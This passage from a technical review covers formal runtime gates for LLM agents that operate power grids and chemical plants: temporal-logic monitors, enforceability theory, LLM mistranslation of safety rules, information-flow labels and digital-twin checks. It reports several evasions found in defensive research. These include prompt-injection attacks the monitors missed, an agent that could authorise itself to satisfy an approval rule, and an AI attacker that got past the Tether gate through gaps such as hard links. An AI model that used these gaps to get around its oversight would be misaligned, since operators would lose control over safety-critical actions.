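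To find violations, a monitor evaluates the negation of the rule, which is open(b) and no approval for b in the last eight hours. It can also report which breaker was involved in each violation.

Under the formula, one approval permits any number of openings for eight hours, so an agent that repeats a command after a lost reply would still comply. To prevent repeated openings, the engineer would have to add a rule that counts the openings made under each approval.

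In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) wrote a counting rule for the limit of two actuations in six hours and ran it on MonPoly, an established monitor for this logic. In their example log, a device operates at hours 0, 2 and 5, and MonPoly reports a violation at hour 5. It reports no violation for operations at hours 30, 33 and 40 because no six-hour period contains all three.

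Another rule, for a building's cooling system, forbids starting a compressor unless its damper has opened in the last three hours. MonPoly flagged a start that came four hours after the damper opened. A rule that checked only the order of events would have allowed it.

### What happened on recorded attacks

Kekatos and colleagues wrote those timed logs themselves, so the logs show what the logic can express but not how well it works in practice. For evidence on real agent behaviour, they replayed runs that other researchers had recorded, including AgentDojo runs with GPT-4o.

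Each of the five general rules requires an earlier approval for one class of risky action: destroying something, disabling a protection, moving money, sending data out, or changing a device or its settings. At least one rule fired on 70.1% of the 1,931 successful attacks and on 36 of the 123 benign runs (29.3%). With so few benign runs, the true rate for them could plausibly be from 22% to 38%.

A gate that interrupts more than a quarter of legitimate tasks is not much use, and Kekatos and colleagues suggest using these rules only to select runs for human review. The false alarms occur mainly because AgentDojo's users give one instruction and never speak again, so the recordings contain no approvals for the rules to check. Each rule then fires on every action in its class, as a simple keyword list would. For example, a rule about transfers fires whether the money goes to pay a bill or to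 a thief.

On STAC, a separate set of 483 recorded attacks built from individually harmless calls, the rules caught 347. The 136 missed attacks ended in actions outside the five classes, such as editing a spam filter. The monitoring software did not cause the misses, since three monitors flagged the same number of attacks: MonPoly, a version of MonPoly with a machine-checked proof of correctness, and an independently written monitor.

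Rules that use more of the history did better. For the banking tasks, the researchers replaced "no transfer without approval" with a rule about the payee:

□ ∀p. ( transfer(p) → ◆ known_payee(p) )

A payee counts as known if it appeared earlier as a sender or recipient in the account data. The injected instructions usually named the attacker's account only in ordinary text, so most transfers to it still triggered the rule. The share of benign banking runs that raised an alarm fell from 44% to 24%, and the share of successful attacks detected fell from 79.2% to 70%.

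That is a good trade-off, but the benign figures come from only 25 runs, in which alarms fell from 11 to 6. Across 700 benign banking runs that Kekatos and colleagues pooled from many models, the payee rule removed 75 alarms. This lowered the alarm rate by about 11 percentage points, compared with 20 for GPT-4o alone. An attacker who can plant a forged payee record in the trace can defeat the simple version of the rule.

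This study used recordings instead of a live agent, so an alarm shows where a gate would have intervened, but not what the agent would have done next. The agent might have tried another way to cause the same harm, or found an acceptable way to finish the task.

These rules may suit a control room better than an office assistant. Switching work already depends on written orders and approvals for named equipment, so the gate could check for those approvals if the utility fed them into the trace.

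### Safety properties and bad prefixes

These monitors checked only *safety properties*, which are rules that forbid something. Any trace that breaks such a rule has a finite beginning, called a *bad prefix*, after which nothing can undo the violation. For the breaker rule, a bad prefix ends with the first unapproved opening. A gate can prevent the violation by refusing the command to open the breaker.

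The rule "every payment is eventually confirmed" is different because it has no bad prefixes. An unconfirmed payment may still be confirmed later, so no finite trace can prove that the rule was broken.

In 2000, Fred Schneider showed that monitors which watch a program as it runs can enforce only safety properties (Ray, 2026, *What Can Be Enforced?*). In 2005, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker described a more powerful monitor, the *edit automaton*, which can hold back an action and insert it later. It can enforce the payment rule by keeping each payment in a buffer until the confirmation arrives, then releasing both.

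This works only if the action can wait. Ray considers a gate that must immediately allow or block an action it cannot undo. Neither choice enforces the rule. If the gate allows the payment, the confirmation may never come, and if it blocks the payment, it may stop a sequence that would have been acceptable.

Buffering can fail on a grid even when there is time to wait. Suppose that whenever a breaker opens, a field crew must eventually confirm that the line is dead. If the gate holds the command to open the breaker until the crew confirms this, the line stays live, so the crew can never confirm it.

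Agent-C's "After" rules have the same limit. While the agent is still working, later calls could nearly always fulfil the duty, so the solver has no grounds for rejecting the current one. If the agent finishes without fulfilling the duty, Agent-C ends the session with an error, but the action that created the duty has already taken effect.

Adding a deadline makes the violation detectable, but the gate still cannot make a crew report within ten minutes. It can refuse the agent's next command, so a better rule would be "no further switching on this line until the crew has confirmed the last operation". This rule is a safety property, and it gives the agent a reason to get the confirmation.

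### Ray's theorem

Ray's main result depends on two requirements for a gate:

- A gate is **sound** if the actions it releases never break the rule, whatever the agent proposes.
- A gate is **transparent** if it leaves every action unchanged whenever the agent's whole sequence complies with the rule.

An operator needs a gate that is both sound and transparent. A gate that blocks every action is sound, and one that allows every action is transparent, but neither is useful.

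Theorem 1 covers any rule that at least one sequence of actions can satisfy. A deterministic gate can enforce the rule soundly and transparently if and only if

1. the rule is a safety property, and
2. the gate's memory is sufficient to recognise the rule's *good prefixes*, the finite traces that are not yet beyond repair.

In Ray's model, this memory consists of a fixed set of internal states, a limited number of stored values, and counters, including separate counters for each item, such as a payee or breaker.

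One direction of the proof shows how to build the gate. The gate follows the trace and blocks any action that would turn a good prefix into a bad one. A blocked action has no effect, so the trace stays good. If the agent's sequence complies, it contains no such action and the gate never intervenes.

For the other direction, suppose the rule is not a safety property. Then some infinite trace x breaks the rule, even though every finite prefix of x is also the start of a compliant trace. Let the agent propose the actions of x one at a time. A transparent gate must allow each action, because the agent might be following a compliant trace. The gate therefore allows all of x, so it is not sound. The second condition follows because a sound and transparent gate leaves a finite sequence unaltered exactly when that sequence is a good prefix, so the gate itself recognises the good prefixes.

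The paper's formal version mistakenly defines a sound gate as one that never lets a bad prefix through. The payment rule has no bad prefixes, so a gate that allowed everything would count as enforcing it, which contradicts the theorem. The proof works if soundness also requires every infinite trace that the gate releases to satisfy the rule, as the definition above does.

The gate cannot enforce any more rules if it is allowed to substitute one action for another or to choose at random. The theorem also assumes that the gate gets correct answers to factual questions, such as whether a line is below its rating. If a fallible judge supplies the answers, the theorem's guarantee no longer holds.

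### Can the rule ever fire?

Before relying on a set of rules, engineers should at least check that each rule could be triggered by some sequence of actions. A rule that refers to "breaker_7" when the control system uses "BRK-07" will never block anything, and a log with no blocked actions might look like proof that the agent is behaving well.

Ray proves that no algorithm can answer this question for every policy in a sufficiently rich language. A language is rich enough if its rules can raise and lower two counters and test whether they are zero, because a policy can then imitate a *Minsky machine*, a simple two-counter computer that can run any program given enough time. In Ray's construction, each agent action carries out one instruction of the program, and a rule forbids the action that would halt the program. That rule can fire only if the program halts, and Alan Turing showed in 1936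 that no general method can determine whether a program halts.

A gate can still enforce such a policy, because at each step it only has to update the counters and check one action. But engineers lose the ability to analyse every possible policy in advance.

They can keep that ability by using a more limited language. In Ray's restricted version, counters only go up, and rules compare them only with fixed numbers. A rule about one breaker cannot depend on another breaker's counter. The problem of deciding whether a policy can fire is then in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the input. It may still take a very long time in the worst case.

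Two simplifications make this possible. If a rule allows at most two operations, the analysis can treat every count above two as the same, because the counter never decreases. If the same rule applies separately to each of 9,000 breakers, analysing one is enough, because any violation involves a single breaker.

The restricted language covers many useful rules, including identity checks before access, spending caps for each payee, and a ban on sending anything after a user withdraws permission. Ray notes that Progent's common rules fit within it.

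Time limits fit the language less well. It can count operations within fixed periods, such as midnight to 6 a.m., if a trusted clock labels each action with its period. Each period gets a new counter, so no counter has to go down. But with a limit of two operations per period, an agent could operate a breaker twice just before 6 a.m. and twice just after. Kekatos and colleagues' MonPoly rule would catch this because its six-hour window moves with the clock. A utility that prefers fixed periods could allow only one operation in each. This guarantees no more than two in any six hours but sometimes blocks a second operation that the original rule would allow.

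## Turning written procedures into rules and proving the rules right

Utilities write their switching procedures in ordinary language, for trained people who know what the author meant. A gate applies only the formula that somebody derived from the text, so it also enforces any mistakes in that formula.

### One procedure, three formulas

Take the earlier rule about repair crews, written as a one-sentence procedure: "Do not re-energise a line until every crew working on it has reported clear." Suppose the control system records when crew c signs on to line l, when c reports clear of l, and when there is a command to close the breaker on l. A correct rule is

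□ ∀l, c. ( close(l) ∧ ◆ on(c, l) → ( ¬on(c, l) S clear(c, l) ) )

The symbol S means "since". For every line and crew, if there is a command to close the line's breaker and the crew has ever signed on to that line, the crew has reported clear and has not signed on again since.

An engineer in a hurry might instead write

□ ∀l. ( close(l) → ◆ ∃c. clear(c, l) )

This rule requires only that some crew has reported clear at some time. If two crews are on the line and one reports clear, the gate releases the closing command even though the other crew may still be touching the conductor. A report from last month's job satisfies the rule too. The rule also blocks harmless work, because the gate blocks any command to energise a new line if no crew has ever reported from it.

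Another mistake is easy to make if the procedure reads "The breaker may close except while a crew is on the line":

□ ∀l. ( ¬crew_on(l) → may_close(l) )

This formula permits closing the line when no crew is on it, but does not forbid closing when a crew is there. A statement of the form "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, so with a crew on the line the rule holds whether or not the gate permits closing. The utility instead needs □ ∀l. ( crew_on(l) → ¬may_close(l) ).

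Neither mistake triggers an error message, because both formulas are syntactically valid. On a day with one crew and one report, they also give the same verdicts as the correct rule.

### How often language models mistranslate

Writing formulas by hand is slow and takes scarce expertise, so researchers have tried using language models instead. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, calls specification the bottleneck. It cites a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into a planning language kept the original meaning.

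In the *Planetarium* benchmark (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, July 2024), a model reads a description of a task and writes the task's starting state and goal in a planning language, so that a conventional planner can work out the steps. The tasks come from three toy worlds: stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting floor tiles. Software converts the model's version and a reference version into graphs and checks whether they match.

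A planner could solve 94.4% of the problems that OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote without being shown examples, but only 24.8% of the problems described the right task. The 34.2% figure is for Google's Gemma 2 27B after training on the benchmark's own data.

These percentages are a poor guide to how current models would translate a safety rule. The models tested are more than two years old, and many of their errors came from adding object types that the given world did not use. Accuracy rose sharply when Zuo and colleagues disregarded those types. Newer models, though, still produce problems that a planner can solve but that don't match the original task. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) put each translation through a parser, a planner, a plan validator and a second language model acting as critic, and allowed two repairs. With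 GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, translations often passed every check without reliably matching the reference, especially when the task involved time or quantities. Some mismatches may be harmless differences in encoding.

Mathematicians who translate statements into Lean have the same problem. In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), human reviewers examined 74 translations that Lean had accepted but a stricter automatic test had rejected, and judged only 16 faithful.

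The closest evidence on safety rules is Newcomb and Ochoa's *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026). They had six models translate each of 15 requirements from real software specifications five times, and checked all 450 formulas by hand. GPT 5.2 was right on 83% of single attempts, Gemini 3 Pro Preview on 81%, Claude Opus 4.5 on 75% and the weakest model, GPT 5-mini, on 63%. Newer models may do better, but even a few percent of wrong rules is too many when the rules protect a repair crew.

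Models did worst on a requirement that allowed a manual override except under two conditions. They tended to write the implication backwards, as in the "may close" formula above. Only 17% of attempts were correct, and four of the six models failed all five tries, so taking the majority answer from repeated attempts would not have helped. By contrast, every model correctly translated a longer requirement about retrying a failed connection until one of several things happened, because its wording followed the structure of the logic. The most common fault overall was a missing phrase, which occurred in 32 formulas. Another 23 formulas could be true even when the requirement was violated, so a gate using one of them would let violations through.

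In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl and Maisel (2026) use one model to write rules and another to criticise them. On a medical benchmark, their rules covered substantially more of the written policy than earlier hand-coded ones. This is an advantage because engineers may not have time to formalise every clause by hand, but a rule can still misrepresent the clause it covers.

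### One clause, three monitors

Some clauses mix conditions about place, time and wording, and a translator who tries to fit them all into one formula may leave one out. In *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026) split each clause into three parts and give each part its own monitor.

One of their clauses, on military medical evacuation, bars an aircraft under the protective medical marking from carrying anything outside its medical function. In the test case, an agent requests the marking, plans a route across the front line, amends the cargo manifest and sends the aircraft over. Each step is acceptable by itself, but the free-text notes on the amended manifest mention ammunition.

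The *spatial* monitor uses a map, stored as a graph, to detect that the aircraft is crossing the line. The *temporal* monitor has recorded that the marking was granted and never revoked. The *semantic* monitor finds the ammunition in the notes. Crossing the line is lawful in itself, so the spatial result only establishes that the clause applies, and the other two monitors determine whether the aircraft has broken it. The graph also represents computers and the data channels between them, so the spatial monitor can also check whether a patient's record could reach a partner who is not allowed to have it.

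Each monitor returns one of four verdicts, and the combined verdict is the worst of the three:

satisfied < presumably satisfied < presumably violated < violated

A "presumably" verdict rests on a guess, such as a keyword match in free text. A guess alone can never lead to a verdict of definite violation. The operator chooses whether the gate blocks presumed violations or refers them to a person.

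Kekatos and colleagues applied the framework to medical evacuation, military supply convoys and civilian handling of personal data. They tested nine attacks and nine legitimate sequences in each military domain. Seven of the nine attacks succeeded with any one monitor, three with the best pair, and one with all three, or none if the gate also blocked presumed violations. The gate blocked no legitimate sequences. In 400 randomised scenarios per domain, it again missed no attacks and blocked nothing legitimate, which puts the true rates of both errors below about 2% for scenarios of this kind.

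The researchers wrote both the attacks and the rules, and they built the convoy scenarios to mirror the evacuation ones, so the second domain adds little independent evidence. The semantic monitor is a fixed list of keywords, so a paraphrase would evade it. Still, the experiment shows that these clauses need all three kinds of evidence. Switching procedures probably do too, because a switching order names a place, imposes a sequence and often comes with free-text notes.

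The tests also exposed a mistranslation. The written policy allowed a record to leave only with proper authority, and the formal rule required somebody to have granted that authority earlier. But the agent had access to the tool for granting it, so it could satisfy the rule by authorising itself. The researchers changed the rule to count only grants from someone other than the agent. A breaker rule that requires "approved(b)" has the same flaw unless it specifies who may approve.

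### Labels that follow the data

Procedures may also restrict where information goes. A rule such as "Do not send network diagrams outside the company" is hard to enforce by checking each command separately, because the agent can copy a diagram into a file with a harmless name and then send that file.

*Tether*, which Google DeepMind released in November 2026, solves this with *information-flow labels*. Every file and network address has a label that gives its confidentiality (Public, Internal, Sensitive or Secret) and its integrity (Trusted or Untrusted). A copy's label is at least as restrictive as its source's, and a file made from several sources gets the most restrictive level among them. The agent also has a label, which rises as the agent reads.

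In *Tether*'s main example, an agent may upload a status report to an outside site but must not upload the company's server inventory. The inventory is Sensitive and the report is Public. The agent issues three commands:

1. Upload the report. The gate allows this because the report is Public.
2. Copy the inventory over the report. The gate allows this too, and raises the report's label to Sensitive.
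3. Upload the report. The gate refuses.

The first and third commands are identical, so no rule about the text of a command could distinguish them. Passing the inventory through more temporary files doesn't change the result, because the label is copied with it. A gate that stores only a log of events would need a separate pattern for every possible chain of copies. With m operations that can copy data, there are m^j patterns for a chain of j copies.

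Because the text of a shell command may not reveal its effects, *Tether* first runs each command in a trial. The command works in a disposable layer on top of the file system, while a proxy holds its outgoing network requests. Software records the command's requests to the operating system and reduces them to 11 kinds of action, such as read, copy and upload. If the policy allows all of these actions, *Tether* makes the file changes permanent and forwards the network requests. Otherwise, it discards both. When *Tether* cannot determine whether data moved from one file to another, it assumes the data did.

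A utility cannot open a breaker as a test and then undo the effects, so it has to test physical commands in a model of the grid.

### A proof for traces of any length

The policy that the *Tether* team tested has 24 rules, and reading them one by one would not show whether some sequence of allowed actions gets around them. The team therefore wrote down seven properties that the policy as a whole should guarantee, and proved them in Lean. Each proof has to establish that

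for every trace a, ¬bad( exec(S₀, a) )

where S₀ is the starting state, exec(S₀, a) is the state after the gate has let the allowed actions in a take effect, and "bad" describes what must never happen.

For one property, "bad" means that the agent's confidentiality label T has risen above Sensitive. The proof works by induction:

- **Start.** The theorem assumes that T is at most Sensitive at the beginning.
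- **Step.** Suppose T is at most Sensitive and the gate allows one more action. Only two kinds of action change T: reading a file and receiving data from the network. Each replaces T with the more restrictive of T and the label of the new data. The policy allows these actions only if the new data is at most Sensitive, so the new T is at most Sensitive as well.

No allowed action can break the property, so it holds however many actions the agent takes. The full theorem also shows that data labelled Secret at the start still has that label if it reaches the agent. Other properties are that Secret data stays on local machines and that the agent cannot gain administrator rights after reading sensitive or untrusted material.

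A language model writes the proofs, and Lean rejects any invalid step, so nobody has to trust the model. If a property is false, the model looks for a counterexample, which is a sequence of allowed actions that ends in the bad state.

A grid operator could prove a similar property, such as "the agent never operates a breaker after reading an untrusted document". Rules with this property would have stopped the agent from acting on the tampered work order, if somebody had labelled the order Untrusted. They would also stop it from acting on any genuine work order with that label.

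Proof reduces how much of the translation people must check, but it does not remove the translation problem. They still have to confirm that seven properties express what the organisation wants, which is easier than confirming that 24 rules have no gaps between them. *interwhen* (2026) divides the work similarly. A model writes a specification from the policy text, then writes a checker and a Lean proof that the checker matches the specification. People need to confirm only that the specification matches the text and contains no conflicting or impossible rules.

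All seven of *Tether*'s properties forbid something, so proving them cannot show that the policy lets legitimate work through. That takes tests.

### What *Tether*'s 100% covers

The team replayed recorded agent runs from two benchmarks of software and system-administration work, MonitoringBenchHonest and LinuxArena. In some runs the agent also carried out a harmful side task. *Tether* blocked all 344 in-scope attacks. It also blocked 5 of 218 legitimate runs on the first benchmark (2.3%) and 69 of 1,372 on the second (5.0%). In 50 of those 74 legitimate runs, the agent had edited a protected system file without being asked to, which many operators would want the gate to stop. In 17 others, a broad text search had opened secret files.

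An attack was in scope only if every action in the run happened in the foreground, was traceable, and had an effect that *Tether* modeled. Runs with background processes or database queries were therefore out of scope. A stricter policy can block those operations, but it would also block legitimate uses of them.

The scope also excludes attacks that break no data-flow rule, such as putting malicious code into a file the agent is allowed to edit. The equivalent in a power system is sending a permitted command for a bad reason. *Tether* reports that 28.2% of MonitoringBenchHonest runs and 22.1% of LinuxArena runs can be judged only by examining their content.

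The false-block rates are probably too low, because the team refined its rules by running them on recordings from the same benchmarks. A company with different habits can expect more interruptions at first.

The Lean proofs cover the 11 kinds of abstract action, and they hold for real commands only if the tracing software identifies those actions correctly. Early versions of the software sometimes failed to do this, so the proofs were valid but did not hold for every real command. An AI attacker instructed to get past the gate succeeded in 40% of attempts, using gaps such as hard links, which give one file a second name. After three rounds of repairs, its success rate was zero.

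### A cheaper check with a limit

A small engineering team may not be able to write a proof for every policy. *Model checking* is easier. Engineers use a language such as TLA+ to describe how the system's state can change, and a program checks every state the system can reach under that description, usually within a chosen limit. One TLA+ check of a design for enforcing rules on agents covered 324 distinct states, to a depth of eight steps, and found no violation.

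That result rules out errors in those 324 states, but there could still be a fault that appears only with a ninth step or an additional device. The proof by induction in *Tether* does not have this limit.

The limit matters even for the one-sentence switching procedure. Suppose an engineer checks the "some crew" formula against the requirement that no breaker closes while a crew is signed on, starting with no crews on the line. The shortest failure takes four steps: crew A signs on, crew B signs on, crew A reports clear, and the breaker closes. A check limited to three steps passes the formula, while a check that allows four finds the fault and prints the sequence.

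### Reviewing rules with the people who know the plant

Reviewers can show a dispatcher the four steps in that printed sequence and ask whether the breaker should close, so the dispatcher doesn't need to read any logic. When two candidate formulas look equally plausible, software can search for a short sequence on which they give different results, and the dispatcher's answer settles which formula is right. Newcomb and Ochoa also recommend a tool that draws a formula as a timeline, and they suggest that engineers define the basic terms, such as "crew signed on", before a model writes any formulas.

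Someone also has to check that the rules cover the whole policy. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) breaks a policy into numbered requirements and links each one to its rules in both directions. The links reveal requirements that have no rule and rules that add restrictions nobody asked for. They cannot show that a rule is correct, because the wrong "some crew" formula would still be linked to the right sentence. The method also compares the rules' verdicts with a language model's judgements on recorded runs, but this measures only whether the rules agree with the model's reading of the policy.

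Someone who did not write the rules should write the test cases. *ToolGuardian* (2026) recommends independently written scenarios and *mutation tests*, in which engineers deliberately damage a rule and see whether any test fails. For example, they could change "every crew" to "some crew". If all the tests still pass, the suite has no case in which one crew meets the condition and another does not.

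Randomly generated cases can reveal mistakes the author did not think of. In the multi-aspect framework, two rules looked up the same authority under different names. The hand-written attacks never included a valid authority, so both lookups failed as expected and the tests passed. When Kekatos and colleagues generated legitimate cases of opening a data channel, the gate refused all 33.

The written procedure may be wrong or out of date. *PolicyGuide* (2026) warns that automatically generated workflows can reproduce errors in the source policy or add restrictions that are not in it, and calls for review by the policy's owners. For a switching rule, the engineers responsible for the procedure should approve the formal version as well as the text.

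A utility should control changes to these rules as strictly as changes to relay settings, and should never give the agent write access to them. A change elsewhere, such as renaming a breaker, can also disable a correct rule. New tools can create similar gaps. Kekatos and colleagues found three tools that could place a patient's record somewhere without triggering the spatial check, and added a test that tries every such tool. The utility should rerun its proofs and scenarios whenever the procedure, the equipment list or the agent's tools change. Reviewers can then use a solver comparison like Progent's to check whether the new rules allow anything the old ones blocked.

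## Predicting the physical effect of an action before releasing it

A switching command can be properly approved, arrive in the right order, name a real breaker, and still overload a line. A gate cannot detect this from the command or the trace, because the overload depends on how power will redistribute once the breaker opens. To predict it, the gate must calculate the command's effect in a digital twin of the grid.

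*A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) describes an agent that answers operators' questions using a digital twin of the Greek transmission network. A gate restricts the agent to listed tools, limits the number of steps, requires approval for actions with side effects, and requires every reported figure to come from the twin's results. These rules held in all 1,416 test runs across four language models. But the gate doesn't use the twin to predict what an approved action would do to the grid, so the operator has to judge that.

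### From a command to a line flow

Rafy's TwinGridShield does use its twin as a gate. A simplified grid illustrates the calculation on the tampered work order. In this grid, one power station sends 90 megawatts (MW) to one town over three identical lines, each rated at 40 MW. The work order calls for the agent to open line 2.

The agent's request first becomes a typed command, "open branch 2". It passes the format check because branch 2 exists.

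The gate then takes a read-only copy of the grid's state, removes line 2 and solves a *DC power flow*. Despite its name, this is an approximation for alternating-current grids. It ignores losses and voltage differences, and treats the flow on a line as proportional to the difference in phase angle between its ends, which is how far the voltage wave at one end runs ahead of the wave at the other. For a whole network, the equations are

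p = AᵀBAθ  and  f = BAθ,

where

- θ lists the angle at each bus (a point where lines meet),
- A records which buses each line connects,
- B holds each line's susceptance, a measure of how readily it carries power,
- p is the net power entering at each bus, and
- f is the flow on each line.

The gate knows p, solves the first equation for θ, and puts θ into the second to get the flows.

Suppose each line in the example carries 300 MW per radian of angle difference, Δθ. With three lines in service, 900 × Δθ = 90, so Δθ is 0.1 radians and each line carries 30 MW. With two lines, 600 × Δθ = 90, so Δθ rises to 0.15 radians and each line carries 45 MW.

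The gate compares this prediction with the safe set S. A state belongs to S if

- the network is connected and the equations have a solution,
- the flow on every branch is within its rating,
- every generator is between its minimum and maximum output, and
- the load that has been disconnected stays within a total limit and a stricter limit for critical customers.

A flow of 45 MW exceeds the 40 MW rating, so the predicted state is outside S. The release function G is 0 and the breaker stays closed. If the town needed only 70 MW, the two remaining lines would carry 35 MW each and the gate would release the same command.

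Rafy's proof that released commands keep the modelled grid inside S is short. The gate releases a command only if G is 1, which by definition means that the predicted state is in S. The proof assumes that the twin exactly predicts the quantities S refers to, so the real state is in S too. The other two assumptions, that every request passes through the gate and that the actuator executes only released commands, ensure that no other command reaches the equipment. Only the assumption of exact prediction connects the predicted state to the real grid, and no real model fully satisfies that assumption.

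### Why the twin scored zero

Rafy tested the gate on the IEEE 14-bus network, using a random program rather than a language model to propose one action per trial. Rafy set the program to propose an unsafe action with probability 0.84 in 500 "attacked" trials and 0.06 in 500 ordinary trials.

The program proposed 421 unsafe actions in the attacked trials. A format check released all 421. A text filter that looked for four visible signs of injection released 210, because disguised instructions and poisoned procedures carried none of those signs. The twin stopped all 421, as well as the 40 unsafe actions proposed in the ordinary trials, and blocked no safe action in either group.

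The 421 does not measure how easily an attacker could hijack a real agent, because Rafy chose the probability behind it. The zero is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Rafy labelled each action safe or unsafe with the same power-flow model, grid state, ratings and limits that the gate used to decide. Only a programming error could have produced a wrong answer. The result is good verification because it shows that the software conforms to its encoded rule, but it does not show that the grid would have been safe. Even taken at face value, 500 trials without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 0.76%, and running more trials of this kind would not make the model more like a real network.

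The encoded rule also doesn't check voltage, because a DC power flow doesn't model it. The gate would therefore release a command that kept every line within its rating even if the command made the town's voltage collapse. Rafy lists further omissions, including dynamic stability, cascading failures, out-of-date records of which lines are in service, and harmful sequences of commands.

### When the model is wrong

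In a second, more informative experiment, Rafy left the gate's model unchanged but labelled the actions using altered loads or line ratings. The table gives the share of unsafe actions the gate accepted.

| Size of error | Loads off by up to this much, in either direction | True ratings below the model's by this much |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.94% | 10.24% |
| 10% | 4.02% | 16.85% |
| 20% | 5.63% | 30.09% |

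Load errors do less damage than rating errors because some are too high and others too low, so they partly cancel in the flow on any one line, while the rating errors are all in the same direction. In the three-line example, suppose the model lists a rating of 50 MW when the true rating is 40 MW. The gate correctly predicts 45 MW on each remaining line and, because this is below 50 MW, releases a command that overloads both.

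The 30% figure may not carry over to a real grid. The standard network has no usable line ratings, so Rafy set most of them at 1.35 times the line's normal flow. Lowering those ratings by 20% leaves only 8% headroom. Many operating states were then unsafe before the agent acted, so Rafy excluded those trials. The direction of the result is more reliable than its size. A utility with one of these gates should audit its line ratings at least as carefully as its meters, because a wrong rating may stay in the database for years.

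Rafy suggests adding safety margins to the ratings, checking that measurements are recent, and using more conservative release thresholds. But if the utility enters 40 MW for every line it isn't sure of, the gate will also refuse harmless commands on lines that can carry 50 MW. Such margins are suited to accidental errors, whereas an attacker who can falsify measurements will choose the error that gets a particular command released.

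### Simulating a plant over time

The flows on a grid settle almost at once, so one calculation can find them. A chemical plant may take minutes or hours to respond, so the gate has to simulate that response. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, give the example of a temperature setpoint that is within its permitted range but can't be reached because the plant's cooling is already at full capacity. A simulation catches this problem, which a near-instant check against a diagram of the plant would miss. But the simulation takes longer, so the agent has time for fewer attempts.

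Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) tested this in *OperAItor* on a simulated plant that makes acetone in a reactor and purifies it in a distillation column. The plant had one to three faults in each of 20 scenarios. An agent could change setpoints, start spare pumps or adjust the feed rate, and a digital twin simulated each proposed action for 30 minutes before release.

One fault is a leak in the drum that collects condensed liquid at the top of the column. An agent with no check on its proposals lowered the drum's level setpoint. The command was valid, but it drew more liquid out of the drum, and the plant tripped at about 23 minutes instead of 46. With the twin, the released plan cut the feed and raised a temperature setpoint. The column then needed less liquid from the drum, so the liquid lasted until the leak ended.

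Rafy's release rule would work badly here because, once a plant is outside its safe set, the rule refuses any action that does not bring it fully back in one step, including actions that would help. Partial repairs can help on grids too. GridDebugAgent, one of Rojas and colleagues' test systems, repaired only 17 of 39 simulated grid emergencies but cut the total number of limit violations by 52.3%. Vyas and Mercangöz therefore let their twin compare proposals with doing nothing. If no proposal restores normal operation, the twin ranks them by whether the plant trips, then by how late it trips, then by how many targets remain unmet. It releases the best proposal if that ranks above doing nothing.

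The plant stopped in 18 of the 20 scenarios when no agent intervened. The table shows how many stops remained with two of the four language models tested.

| Check before release | GPT-5 nano, deciding every 5 minutes | GPT-5 nano, deciding on new events | Llama 3.2 3B, deciding on new events | Seconds per decision (GPT-5 nano, new events) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond format | 9 | 7 | 13 | 8 |
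| Second call to the same model as a judge | 11 | 6 | 15 | 20 |
| Digital twin | 5 | 7 | 12 | 118 |
| Rules on evidence, authority and procedure | 5 | 5 | 7 | 28 |
| The same rules plus a simulation | 6 | 7 | 9 | 99 |

The twin helped most when GPT-5 nano could intervene every five minutes, which gave the model many chances to make things worse. The twin made no difference when the same model acted only on new events. Rules that make no predictions about the process did as well as the twin or better in all three columns, perhaps partly because their error messages steered a weak model towards something useful. In the four scenarios where a single pump failed, Llama did nothing when unchecked, but started the spare within two and a half minutes under the rules. Each combination ran only once per scenario, so a gap of one or two stops may be chance. All four models are also small and far behind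 the best of 2026.

The conditions also favoured the twin. It was an exact copy of the simulated plant, so its predictions had no model error, and the simulation paused while it worked. A real plant would keep running, and the fastest fault would trip it about seven minutes after the fault began. GPT-5 nano with the twin would take two of those minutes to make one decision, and Qwen3 8B, running on the researchers' own hardware, would take more than five and a half.

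### States with no safe way out

In four of Vyas and Mercangöz's scenarios, the condenser lost its cooling. The plant was still running when the monitoring software confirmed the fault, but none of the single actions they evaluated could keep it within limits for the next half hour, although a combination might have. Even so, a violation can be unavoidable from a state that satisfies every limit, and a gate that checks only the next state may release a command that leads to one.

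*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a tank that must stay below 100 litres. Its inlet valve admits one to two litres per second when open, up to one litre per second flows out, and the valve must hold each new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. If the tank contains 95 litres when an agent asks to open the valve, it will contain at most 97 litres a second later, so a check of only the next state would allow the action. But the valve must then stay open for two more seconds, after which the tank may contain 101 litres.

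Control engineers avoid this with *invariant sets*. A set of states is invariant under a given controller if a system that starts inside it never leaves. For a gate, the useful version is a *control-invariant set*. A set C is control-invariant if

for every state x in C, some permitted action u keeps f(x, u) in C,

where f(x, u) is the state that follows. If C lies entirely within the physical limits, a gate can release only those actions whose next state is in C. The system then always has at least one safe action available, and the same reasoning applies again at the next step, and the next. In Rafy's rule, this would mean replacing the safe set S with a control-invariant set inside it.

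*A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) explains that with uncertain systems the property must hold for every disturbance within a stated bound. In the three-line grid example with a 70 MW town, opening one line leaves 35 MW on each of the others, which is safe. If a storm then takes out a second line, the last one has to carry 70 MW but is rated for only 40 MW. Utilities normally plan to survive the loss of any single component, so they would want the gate to test the state after such a loss as well as the state after the command.

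### Shields for learned controllers

A *shield* is a gate that software constructs from a formal rule and a simplified model. Researchers developed shields for reinforcement learning, because some of the actions a controller tries while learning could do damage. Alshiekh and colleagues build one for the water tank in four steps:

1. Write the rules about the level and the valve as a small state machine, and do the same for what engineers know about the flows.
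2. Combine the two into a game. In each round, an opponent picks any flow within the known bounds and the controller sets the valve. The tank's game has 602 states.
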